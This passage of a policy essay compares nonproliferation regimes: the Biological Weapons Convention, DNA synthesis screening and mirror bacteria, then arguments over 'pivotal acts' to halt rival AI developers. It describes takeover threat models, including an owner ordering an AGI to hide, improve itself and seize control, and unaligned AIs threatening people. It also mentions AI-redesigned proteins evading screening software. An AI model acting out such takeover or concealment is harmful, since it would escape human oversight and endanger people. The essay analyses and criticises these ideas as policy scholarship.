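The case is therefore weaker support for control than people often assume. Anyone who cites Asilomar to show that good safety rules let a dangerous technology spread safely still has to show that this technology was dangerous. The case is equally weak evidence about halts, since a short pause on mostly harmless experiments would have ended well whether or not anyone obeyed it. This doesn't make the pause a mistake. The committee didn't know how large the hazard was, and delaying some experiments by seven months was a small loss compared with the benefit of having time to find out and to design safer hosts. Berg and colleagues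 acknowledged in 1975 that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

Another complaint is that Asilomar left out weapons and ethics. The conference statement covers risks to laboratory workers, the public, animals and plants, but not germ warfare or whether people should alter human genes. The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree within a few days, because most biologists wanted to avoid accidents and could judge a proposal for preventing them. The omission of weapons matters more for control, because containment relies on scientists wanting to keep the microbe inside, whereas someone building a weapon wants it to get out.

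### A ban without inspectors

Governments had addressed weapons separately in the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It prohibits members from developing, making, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons. The convention halts only one use of biology, and members may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines.

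That permission makes the ban hard to check, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment. The convention has no inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) attributes this partly to some powerful countries seeing less need to monitor one another, because they thought biological weapons less effective than others they already had. Chemical weapons seemed more useful on the battlefield, and the treaty banning them does provide for monitoring. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection agreement for biological weapons, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

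The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and used gene splicing. In 1979 a leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the programme's existence until 1992. The ban had failed to stop a major power from developing these weapons, and the secrecy that hid the violation also kept outsiders from questioning whether the laboratory could control them safely.

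Trager still thinks the convention probably did a great deal of good. He points out that only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. He grants that nobody can be very confident about what governments would have built without the convention. The lack of public claims is weak evidence, because a state that breaks the ban has good reason to hide its weapons. The effect on scientists seems more important. A secret programme cannot recruit openly, publish its results or easily buy foreign equipment, and a small country may find that too great a burden even if the Soviet Union did not.

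An unverified ban therefore seems to work best on governments that don't much want the weapon. It gives them a reason to expect restraint from others, but no way to find out who is cheating. It also does little about individuals or small groups, who need much less than an army does.

### Screening orders for DNA

Gene splicing originally required scientists to start with DNA from a living organism or a virus. Now they can send a company a sequence, a string of letters that describes the DNA they want, and the company makes the DNA chemically and posts it to them. Researchers who assembled a virus's genome from scratch in 2002 spent $300,000, but the same material would now cost less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from an American research institute.

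So many laboratories use synthetic DNA that nobody could keep the technology scarce, but governments can still try to keep particular sequences from particular people. A supplier screens each order by comparing it with a list of sequences that could help someone make a dangerous microbe or toxin, and by checking that the customer has a legitimate purpose. If the order raises concern, the supplier can question the customer, refuse the order or report it.

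IFP and its partners compared more than 200 possible points of intervention against a biological attack and found none as promising as the purchase of synthetic DNA. Almost every route to engineering a microbe that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it reveals more about a buyer's intentions than an order for a pipette does. Only about 200 companies worldwide make DNA as long as a gene, and about 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

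Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* traces it to software that private developers wrote in the mid-2000s. Suppliers formed groups to share standards, and the American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Many of the largest companies screen their orders, but others do not. Their reluctance is understandable, because the supplier pays for screening while the whole world benefits, and no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

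Screening DNA orders is not expensive. IFP reports that free software can check sequences, so the main expense is checking customers. In one study, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, which was at least as accurate. For Britain, IFP cites an estimate that each pound spent on mandatory screening would save £3.50 by preventing pandemics. That estimate is much less certain than the cost of checking a customer, because it depends on guesses about the likelihood of an event that has never happened.

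### How many suppliers have to screen

A buyer needs only one careless supplier, which makes screening look like a weakest-link good. IFP argues that screening can still work well with coverage well below 100%, if buyers cannot tell which suppliers screen and if suppliers report suspicious orders. It aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 suppliers screen perfectly and that a malicious buyer picks one at random. If a refusal has no consequences, the buyer can try again, and screening only causes delay. If a refusal leads to an investigation that stops the buyer, the first order has an 80% chance of ending the plot. That risk may also deter some people from ordering at all. IFP compares this to hidden tracking devices in cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars to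 avoid.

In IFP's own model, screening achieves almost nothing when only a small minority of suppliers do it. Raising the share from 10% to 20% makes little difference, and protection improves quickly only above 50 or 60%. The pattern is plausible, but the thresholds depend on assumptions about how attackers would behave, and there is no record of real attempts to check them against. A single determined expert may also react differently from car thieves, who commit many crimes and learn from each other's arrests.

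IFP describes a 2025 study of existing screening in which many suppliers seemed to ship potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Specialists argued about its methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies done with governments and industry confirmed the general finding.

AI has exposed a different weakness in screening programs, which look for resemblance to known dangerous sequences. AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different while its function may stay the same. For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues generated thousands of such variants on a computer and found that screening software missed many of them. They worked with suppliers and software makers on a fix before publishing in *Science*. According to Donlon, a writer for the engineering site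 GlobalSpec, the updated programs caught 97% of the variants judged most dangerous.

The variants were computer predictions, and it is unclear how the proteins would perform in the real world, so the remaining 3% does not mean that 3% of attacks would succeed. The study is good evidence that screening software needs regular testing and repair, and that repair can be fast when the people who find a flaw tell the suppliers first. IFP regards coverage as the more urgent problem because even the best software has no effect at a company that doesn't use it.

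### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its DNA screening framework with a policy that has penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

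The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Laboratories that own one no longer have to send each order to a supplier, so suppliers become a weaker chokepoint as the machines spread. The policy therefore requires new machines to run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Like a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, this is a system-level control meant to make up for the wider distribution of dangerous equipment.

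American specialists gave the policy a qualified welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder but found parts of it vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it does not cover machines already in use, which manufacturers may, but need not, offer to replace or buy back. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness to build resilience against both natural and deliberate pandemics.

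The policy's largest gap, which the 1976 guidelines shared, is that it binds only people who take federal money. Private laboratories and individuals can buy DNA from any supplier. This mattered less in 1976, because the guidelines aimed to prevent accidents and most of the relevant scientists had federal grants. Screening is aimed at people who intend harm, and they are unlikely to seek federal grants. The policy hinders them only if suppliers that want federally funded customers decide to screen everyone.

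There is some sign that American rules can improve DNA screening even abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening program because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American research grants. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market may spread screening around the world without a treaty. When the United States restricted its own encryption companies in the 1990s, foreign buyers turned to other suppliers. A rule about what Americans may buy instead gives foreign suppliers a reason to meet the American standard.

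A rule covering every supplier would need legislation. NTI wants Congress to combine two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers all suppliers selling to American and foreign customers. The Senate bill would require binding regulations within a year of its passage, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation. Neither bill had become law when the White House issued its policy. In June a group of scientists and executives, including the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's Sam Altman, had published an open letter supporting mandatory screening and recordkeeping. They argued that records would let investigators trace a threat that got past screening, and that the prospect of being traced would discourage misuse.

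Other governments were moving in the same direction by mid-2026. The European Union had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, Britain had made mandatory screening a priority, and New Zealand had introduced a bill. China matters at least as much, because it has about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA. IFP says leading Chinese suppliers have taken significant steps on their own.

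### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse of each. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which might be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody can make a mirror cell.

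In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had once hoped to build a mirror cell themselves, asked in *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The group argued that it could find enough nutrients with no handedness to survive, even though much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. They concluded that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop them.

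The appeal reverses the bargain of 1975, because the group opposed creating mirror bacteria even with built-in biological containment. A likely reason is that some cells could escape and live even under the 1976 standard, which allowed one in 100 million to survive outside the lab. A litre of dense bacterial culture holds about a trillion cells, so spilling it would leave about 10,000 survivors. That was tolerable for *E. coli*, whose survivors would face competitors and immune systems that had always dealt with such bacteria. If a mirror bacterium has no natural enemies, even one survivor might be too many. Someone could also remove the built-in weakness on purpose, and scientists could not safely release the organism to find out how it behaves outside the lab.

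The scientists allowed that new evidence might show mirror life to be safe, and they supported continued work on mirror molecules. But their request has no planned end, whereas the 1974 pause was meant to allow time to find safeguards.

Biologists discussed the question at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told *Nature* that year that almost everyone agreed creating mirror life was a very bad idea. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported in June that scientists were still pushing to ban or heavily restrict such research. A month later, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found that mirror life was still hypothetical but that preventing it was harder than it might seem.

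It is difficult to decide where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in a cell, could make mirror medicines far more easily, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Stopping early leaves a wide margin of safety but rules out useful chemistry. If research continues until just short of a living cell, many laboratories will have most of what they would need to finish one.

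A halt is easiest to agree on when nobody has the technology, since no company depends on selling it and no army has planned around it. Mirror bacteria also seem to offer little that mirror molecules could not. Nobody has built one, but that is not yet evidence that the scientists' appeal against building them works. Those scientists thought the task would take at least another decade, so most laboratories could not so far have built one even if they had ignored the appeal.

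## The claim that one safe AI must stop all the others

The biologists who oppose mirror bacteria are asking every laboratory in the world not to create them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does not expect AI developers to agree on anything similar. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that the first developer to build a safe and very powerful AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. He called this a "pivotal act". The revised version that MIRI now publishes uses the term "pivotal use" but keeps the argument.

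He discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, and the far more capable systems he expects to follow it.

### From one safe system to a halt for everyone else

Yudkowsky's essay is a long list of difficulties, and this argument runs through several of them. Set out in order, it goes as follows:

1. An AI much more intelligent than people will kill everyone unless its developers have aligned it.
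2. Developers who align their own AI do not thereby make anyone else's AI safe.
3. Other developers will soon be able to build an equally powerful AI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods.
4. At least one of these developers will build it without aligning it.
5. Agreements to hold back only buy time, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth.
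6. Nothing weaker than a very powerful AI could stop all the other developers.
7. Therefore the first developer with an aligned and very powerful AI must use it to stop the others, while few or none of them have one.

Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to build one too. He names Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders openly dismissed talk of AGI safety, as an example of carelessness.

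He also rules out a modest pivotal act, because if people could stop every rival without a dangerous AI, they could do it today, and they can't. Restricting an AI to harmless tasks would not stop the others either. He remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of a sufficient act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models, using tiny machines that hunt them down. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of the power needed.

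The argument moves from controlling a single system to halting every developer but one. One developer's safe AI does not make its rivals' AIs safe, but that alone does not mean the developer must stop its rivals. Yudkowsky adds that the rivals will catch up, that one of them will be careless, and that nothing milder than a pivotal act will stop them. The conclusion then follows if safe AIs could not contain an unsafe one and if the pivotal act would be less dangerous than leaving the rivals alone.

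Yudkowsky thinks that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could mean everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second, which would leave no time for defence. He would settle for an AI that carried out the pivotal task of stopping all the others with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the rivals are to fail. If five rivals each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 41%, so a pivotal act with a 50% chance of causing one makes matters worse. If each rival has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one rises to about 97% and the act looks much better. Yudkowsky is pessimistic enough about alignment to find the higher figure more plausible, but his pessimism applies to the first developer too. The act makes sense only if that developer succeeds at something its rivals will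 almost certainly fail at. This could happen if alignment is slow and expensive and the rivals skip it, but then the first developer might do as much good by giving away its method and helping to pay for its use.

Stopping every other AI also requires the most demanding kind of control over a single system, because an AI that can do this can also kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents a meltdown.

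Later evidence supports the premise that rivals would catch up. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best closed and downloadable models, much shorter than Yudkowsky's two years, although none of these models can destroy the world. AI companies make a similar point when they explain why they do not stop on their own. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's remark that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Companies that want to keep going have an interest in making this argument, but Epoch AI's measurement also supports it.

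### When every AI obeys its owner

Yudkowsky worries about AIs that nobody can control. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) that even if developers solved that problem, misuse of AI could still lead to disaster.

Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders. He thinks training an AI to obey is easier than giving it good values of its own, and an obedient AI lets its developers correct their mistakes. The people in charge also tend to like power, and they prefer their own values to an average of everyone else's.

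He then argues that the first owner probably won't stop the others. If AI improves fairly gradually, the first AGI will not be able to build tiny machines that melt chips. It would have to sabotage rival projects by breaking into their computers, and monitor the world closely to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate into a nuclear war, and the heads of a company may not have the nerve to try. A government would be more willing, but its attempt would also be more likely to start a war.

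AGIs therefore multiply. They also become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI designs a better one. Sooner or later some owner tells his AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. It could build automated factories underground or far from Earth until it had a weapon nobody could counter. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all would do better if nobody did. When people play such a game repeatedly, fear of retaliation can stop them from betraying each other. Here the first to attack probably wins, so the others never get the chance to retaliate.

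No AI in this scenario malfunctions. Guaranteeing that an AI obeys its owner is useless when the owner is the attacker, so nearly all the danger comes from who the owners are and how many there are. If one owner in twenty were ruthless enough to strike, a group of five would include at least one such owner about 23% of the time, and a group of fifty about 92%. Herd thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of these systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely. He points out that the nuclear stand-off, which his scenario resembles, has so far involved only nine countries.

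The best objection came from a reader who thought Herd's claim that a pivotal act would be very difficult contradicted the claim that whoever attacks first will probably win. An attack that defeats every rival and prevents new ones from appearing is a pivotal act. If a villain can carry it out, someone who only wants to prevent a catastrophe should be able to as well. If the villain can't, his victory will not last, because somebody will build another AGI and challenge him.

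Herd accepted that the same capabilities would serve both purposes. He replied that a successful act can still be bloody and dangerous, so decent people will put it off while ruthless ones will not. He concluded that the worst owner tends to attack first and then controls the future.

This reply saves part of the argument. Someone willing to kill millions has more ways to win than someone who isn't, so a villain may be able to attack before anyone else has an acceptable way to prevent it. But the argument now depends on a prediction about how powerful people will behave, and Herd revised that prediction two days after publishing. He added that the first groups to control an AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky, because the alternative would look so bad to them. He hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of their AGI to win over other governments,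 and use as little force as possible to enforce the moratorium.

The history of nuclear weapons is a rough test of Herd's predictions. As another reader noted, the United States did not block the Soviet atomic project before Moscow had the bomb, although doing so might have preserved the American monopoly. This fits Herd's original expectation that the first holder will hesitate. The world's survival so far fits his forecast of disaster less well, but the comparison is imperfect because a nuclear state that strikes first can expect retaliation, whereas Herd's attacker expects to escape it.

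### What happens to a developer that plans to stop the others

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote that dozens of people had put a version of Yudkowsky's argument to him, some joking and at least a dozen serious. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he summarized it in three steps. AGI could cause human extinction unless developers align it very carefully. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy its competitors' hardware.

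Critch agreed that AGI was dangerous and that an unsafe project would probably appear if the others kept running. But he wanted to change "the group allows" to "the world allows", because the original wording assumes that only the first developer could stop the others, which is the point in dispute. He thought a company would probably develop surprising abilities well before AGI and could demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed such things were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

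His other objections concern what happens long before any such act. A company that intends to sabotage its competitors, whether through hacking, physical attacks, threats or manipulating public opinion, must hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it. As the company grows, its staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they ever get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can defend itself, and people act rashly under that kind of pressure.

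The plan is also likely to leak to rivals, because employees move between companies. Competitors who learn of it will race harder to avoid depending on somebody else's theory of safety, and they may also fear for their physical safety. Both reactions make them take more risks. A plan to reduce the number of holders (N) therefore raises the risk from each holder (p) in the meantime, even if nobody ever carries it out.

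Critch thought humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable AI hardware without explosives, for example with electromagnetic pulses, in case an AI escaped onto the internet or a country developed one irresponsibly. But he didn't think AI developers should be the ones planning to use them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed that many people and institutions could together achieve what others expected from one dramatic act. This would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

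One reader replied that people who favour pivotal acts doubt that governments will listen, and are not committing a fallacy. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they cannot persuade the United Nations to care. Another reader described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would not need anyone's agreement, while a ruler of the whole world could stop AI projects without a superintelligence. Any realistic plan needs some of both abilities, with more of one making up for less of the other.

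The disagreement is about politics more than logic. The case for a pivotal act therefore depends on a very confident political forecast, as Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano expected an agreement not to build powerful AI to be hard to reach, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival. He also pointed out that a laboratory with enough power to limit everyone's access to computers could dictate almost anything else. Governments would see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence, and he thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would respond.

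In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development, according to Fortune (2026). This is the kind of appeal to outsiders that Critch had in mind. But they asked because the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace, and without them, even a persuaded government cannot yet replace a pivotal act.

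### Protecting the world without stopping the others

A developer that can protect the world from its rivals does not have to stop them. Christiano described one version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes guarantee a good result by copying the opponent's strategy.

Suppose that unaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources, and that people with well-aligned AIs control the other 99%. Those people amount to 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AIs. If every group can copy whatever the unaligned AIs do, each should do about as well as they do, so the people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use, a group of people of similar size has a comparable one that gains a similar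 amount of "flexible influence", which they can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

On this view, the number of developers matters less than the share of resources that careless ones control. A thousand careless developers with a combined 1% of the world's computing power would be a tolerable problem, but one careless developer with half of it would not. Safety would still require some limit on the resources careless developers control, but it would not require halting the technology's spread.

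Christiano listed several ways the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that alignment fails, because unaligned AIs would then have better thinking than people could copy. An unaligned AI could also threaten to kill people, a threat that people could not use against an AI that does not care about human lives. In the comments on the essay, he added that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

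Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, raised a deeper difficulty in the same discussion. Christiano wanted AIs to be corrigible, which roughly means that they leave people in control and respect their wishes. Dai objected that people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve of copying it, so an AI that defers to them will lose ground to one that defers to nobody. Christiano answered that a corrigible AI would follow what its users would want after careful reflection, such as gaining useful resources while keeping them in control, and not just the narrow requests that occur to them. Dai and others still found it unclear how an AI could work out such wishes while remaining safe. Dai added that if the strategy-stealing assumption proved false or too hard to make true, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to stop every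 unaligned AI, or to persuade the world's governments to do so. The dispute about strategy-stealing is therefore partly about whether anyone needs a pivotal act.

The assumption also concerns shares of influence, not survival. If the holders of 1% of the world's resources can release a plague that kills everybody, the other 99% is no use to anyone. The idea works against competitors who want more influence, but not against anyone who can destroy everything with few resources.

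Three years later, Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act "misguided" and described more ordinary ways in which aligned AIs could reduce the danger. They could speed up research on alignment, produce convincing demonstrations of the risk, and use the resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise have exploited to grow explosively. None of these steps has to be decisive by itself. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that before any system could overpower humanity with tiny machines, earlier systems would have either transformed research or caused a disaster by more mundane means. Yudkowsky expects much sharper jumps. If he is right, the first dangerous AI will appear in a world without strong AI defences.

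A reader of Critch's essay made the case for defence by questioning the step that Critch had accepted. Even if unsafe projects continued, the reader argued, the owners of a safe AI could help people to withstand them:

- They could supply direct defences, such as vaccines against an engineered virus.
- They could promise to shut down any AI that attacks people, which breaks far fewer norms than shutting it down in advance.
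- They could help rivals to reach compromises, so that fewer of them had a reason to attack.

A safe project that began with a lead might also extend it peacefully, by earning more and doing better research. The reader admitted that attack is often easier than defence, and that a project that spends time and money on safety may lose its lead to others that do not.

Defence also has to cope with an attacker who hides. Deterrence works between nuclear states partly because a government can usually tell who launched a missile. In Herd's scenario, nobody knows about the secret factory until it is too late. Five projects are easier to watch than five thousand, so defence by many holders may work only if there are not too many of them. Holders also cannot contain one another's failures if most of those failures are invisible until they become catastrophes.

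### Safe systems in an unsafe society

Yudkowsky and Herd both think the danger comes from an AI or an owner that means harm or does not care. Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee perfect control, and he also argues that harm can come from systems that all behave as intended. He writes that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned as a group.

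One of his examples is a program that tells police where to patrol. Officers record more crime wherever the program sends them, and it uses those records to send even more officers there. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can keep reinforcing itself even when the records are accurate for every area the police patrol. In another example, a small group of hackers gives up on a target because they don't know the software it uses. An aligned AI explains the software, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each answer is acceptable alone, but together they make the attack possible.

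Großmann also cites experiments with groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues built agents from models trained to follow the constitution of Anthropic's Claude, which describes how the model should behave. Organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on the constitution's ethical principles. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and found that private communication could lead them to work against each other. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies are therefore evidence that today's safety training does not carry over reliably to groups, but only weak evidence of what perfectly aligned agents would do.

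His examples do not support limiting how many actors have AI. The patrol program needs only one police force and one supplier. A single company can run millions of copies of one model for its customers, and those copies can interact in harmful ways. Limiting where and how people use AI agents would do more than limiting the number of holders, which would leave most of these harms in place.

One can still make a weaker case for having few holders. Großmann imagines AI agents flooding a public body with applications or comments, and recommends that developers and the affected institution work out a response together. Three developers can do that faster than three hundred. But this argument works only if a few powerful developers would cooperate with public institutions instead of ignoring them, a premise Großmann does not supply.

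Großmann's argument also creates a problem for anyone who wants one safe AI to stop the others. A developer that carried out a perfect pivotal act would still release its AI into a society of people, companies and governments, where harmful loops could arise without any rival. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement in which MIRI called for AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. He objects that nobody will ever finish the task of alignment, so waiting for a solution could delay measures that are already necessary. If he is right, a halt on MIRI's terms would never end. He wants society to invest in resilience, clear responsibility for what AI agents do, and continuous monitoring of their effects. He shows that controlling individual systems is insufficient and that more must be done, but this doesn't justify preferring nonproliferation over other remedies.

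### What the argument proves

If every premise of Yudkowsky's argument is true, somebody has to stop the unsafe projects, and a developer with a safe AI may be the only one who can. If a premise is false, part of the conclusion may still hold, depending on which premise it is.

| Disputed premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| Rivals will soon catch up | The first developer has time to improve its methods and share them, and governments have time to act |
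| At least one rival will be careless or ruthless | The rivals can keep their AI, and the remaining task is to help them to control it |
| Safe AIs cannot contain an unsafe one | Defence can replace a halt, as long as careful holders keep most of the resources |
| Nobody else can stop the rivals in time | Unsafe projects still have to stop, but governments can stop them by law or treaty |
| The pivotal act is safer than leaving rivals alone | The danger is real, but the act would make it worse |

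The premises about rivals are the best supported, since AI companies catch up with one another and differ in how careful they are. The premise about containment is much less certain, because it depends on weapons and defences that do not exist yet. Someone who rejects the containment premise can accept everything Yudkowsky says about careless developers and still favour defence over a halt.

The last premise is the weakest. It requires a company to keep control of the most dangerous AI ever built while attacking the property of rivals and foreign governments, some of which have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky's own doubts about alignment weaken this premise, and so do Critch's account of how such a company would behave and Christiano's account of how governments would respond. Someone who accepts all the other premises has a strong reason to want unsafe projects stopped, but not yet a reason to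 want an AI company to stop them by force.

Even a successful act would leave one group in control of a machine that no one else could resist. The act keeps the group's AI from killing everyone, but it does not restrain the group. Herd's fear that the most ruthless owner will strike first also applies to the first owner.

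## The proposal to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists

Governments could let several companies build powerful AI and still try to keep it away from people who would use it to kill. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed this. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. Their nonproliferation plan concerns only malicious actors such as terrorists. For rivalry between great powers, they proposed separately that states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter any of them from seeking sole control of AI.

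Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sets out the reasoning behind such plans in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). AI is getting better at writing software and doing science, which may make it much easier to attack a power grid or release an engineered virus. Enough people want to do such things that some will try, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. Toner accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion that the world must stop the dangerous models from spreading.

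### Chips, weights and safeguards

A terrorist group could train a dangerous model itself, steal one, or use somebody else's. The plan has a measure against each route:

- **Compute security** means tracking advanced chips so that governments can restrict who gets them. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest security features in the chips' firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware.
- **Information security** means locking down the weights of any model that could help with a catastrophic attack, since a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training.
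- **AI safeguards** are technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack when a malicious customer asks.

Compute security and information security limit how many actors possess dangerous AI. Safeguards control individual systems, but they also serve the plan's aim, because without them a terrorist could get the capability he wants by using a model through an ordinary account, without possessing it.

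A group that fails by one route can try another. Suppose that each of the three measures stops 90% of the groups that try to get past it, independently of the others. A group that tries all three routes then has a 27% chance of getting through. The measures also depend on one another. Someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, and guarding one company's weights achieves little once another company publishes an equally capable model.

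### Why a fixed target gets harder to guard

Toner's main objection is that a given AI capability gets harder to contain over time. A policy can target frontier models or a fixed capability, such as being able to guide a novice through engineering smallpox in a garage. Frontier models keep getting more expensive to train, so few organisations can build them, but matching a given capability gets cheaper every year. Protection against terrorists has to target a fixed capability, because smallpox is no less deadly once better models exist.

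Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and the enrichment it requires, kept falling. At first inspectors could watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective. She writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

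Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the computing needed for a given level of capability falls. They used the results of 179 models on 38 tests to place every model on a single scale of capability. They then described a model's position on that scale as

capability = k × ln(training computing) + b

where k measures how much extra computing helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. If capability stays the same while b rises by that much, the computing needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

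The table applies this central estimate, and those from two of Meta's model families, to a capability that costs $100 million to train when it first appears.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold (from Llama 2) | $25 million | $6.3 million | $1.6 million |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.46 million |
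| Twentyfold (from Llama 3.1) | $5 million | $250,000 | $12,500 |

At the central rate, even chip controls strong enough to make computing ten times as expensive for a criminal group would delay the group from affording the same capability by only about 15 months.

The illustration depends on how fast methods improve, which is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and they assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs. Their scale also averages many skills, but an attack may depend on one skill whose training requirements fall faster or slower than those of the rest.

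The illustration understates the cost in some ways. It covers only the computing for training, but a real project also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments. It also assumes that a newcomer knows the latest methods, some of which companies can keep secret. Other gaps make the estimate too high, because chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance, and Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from another model's answers and can be a cheap way to catch up.

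Most important, a terrorist group needn't train a model if someone else publishes a suitable one. Running one is already cheap. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that one long simulated cyberattack with a downloadable model costs $1.19. So the group's budget may matter less than the number of organisations that can afford to train such a model, because each of them could publish it or fail to protect it.

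### Preparing before a capability spreads

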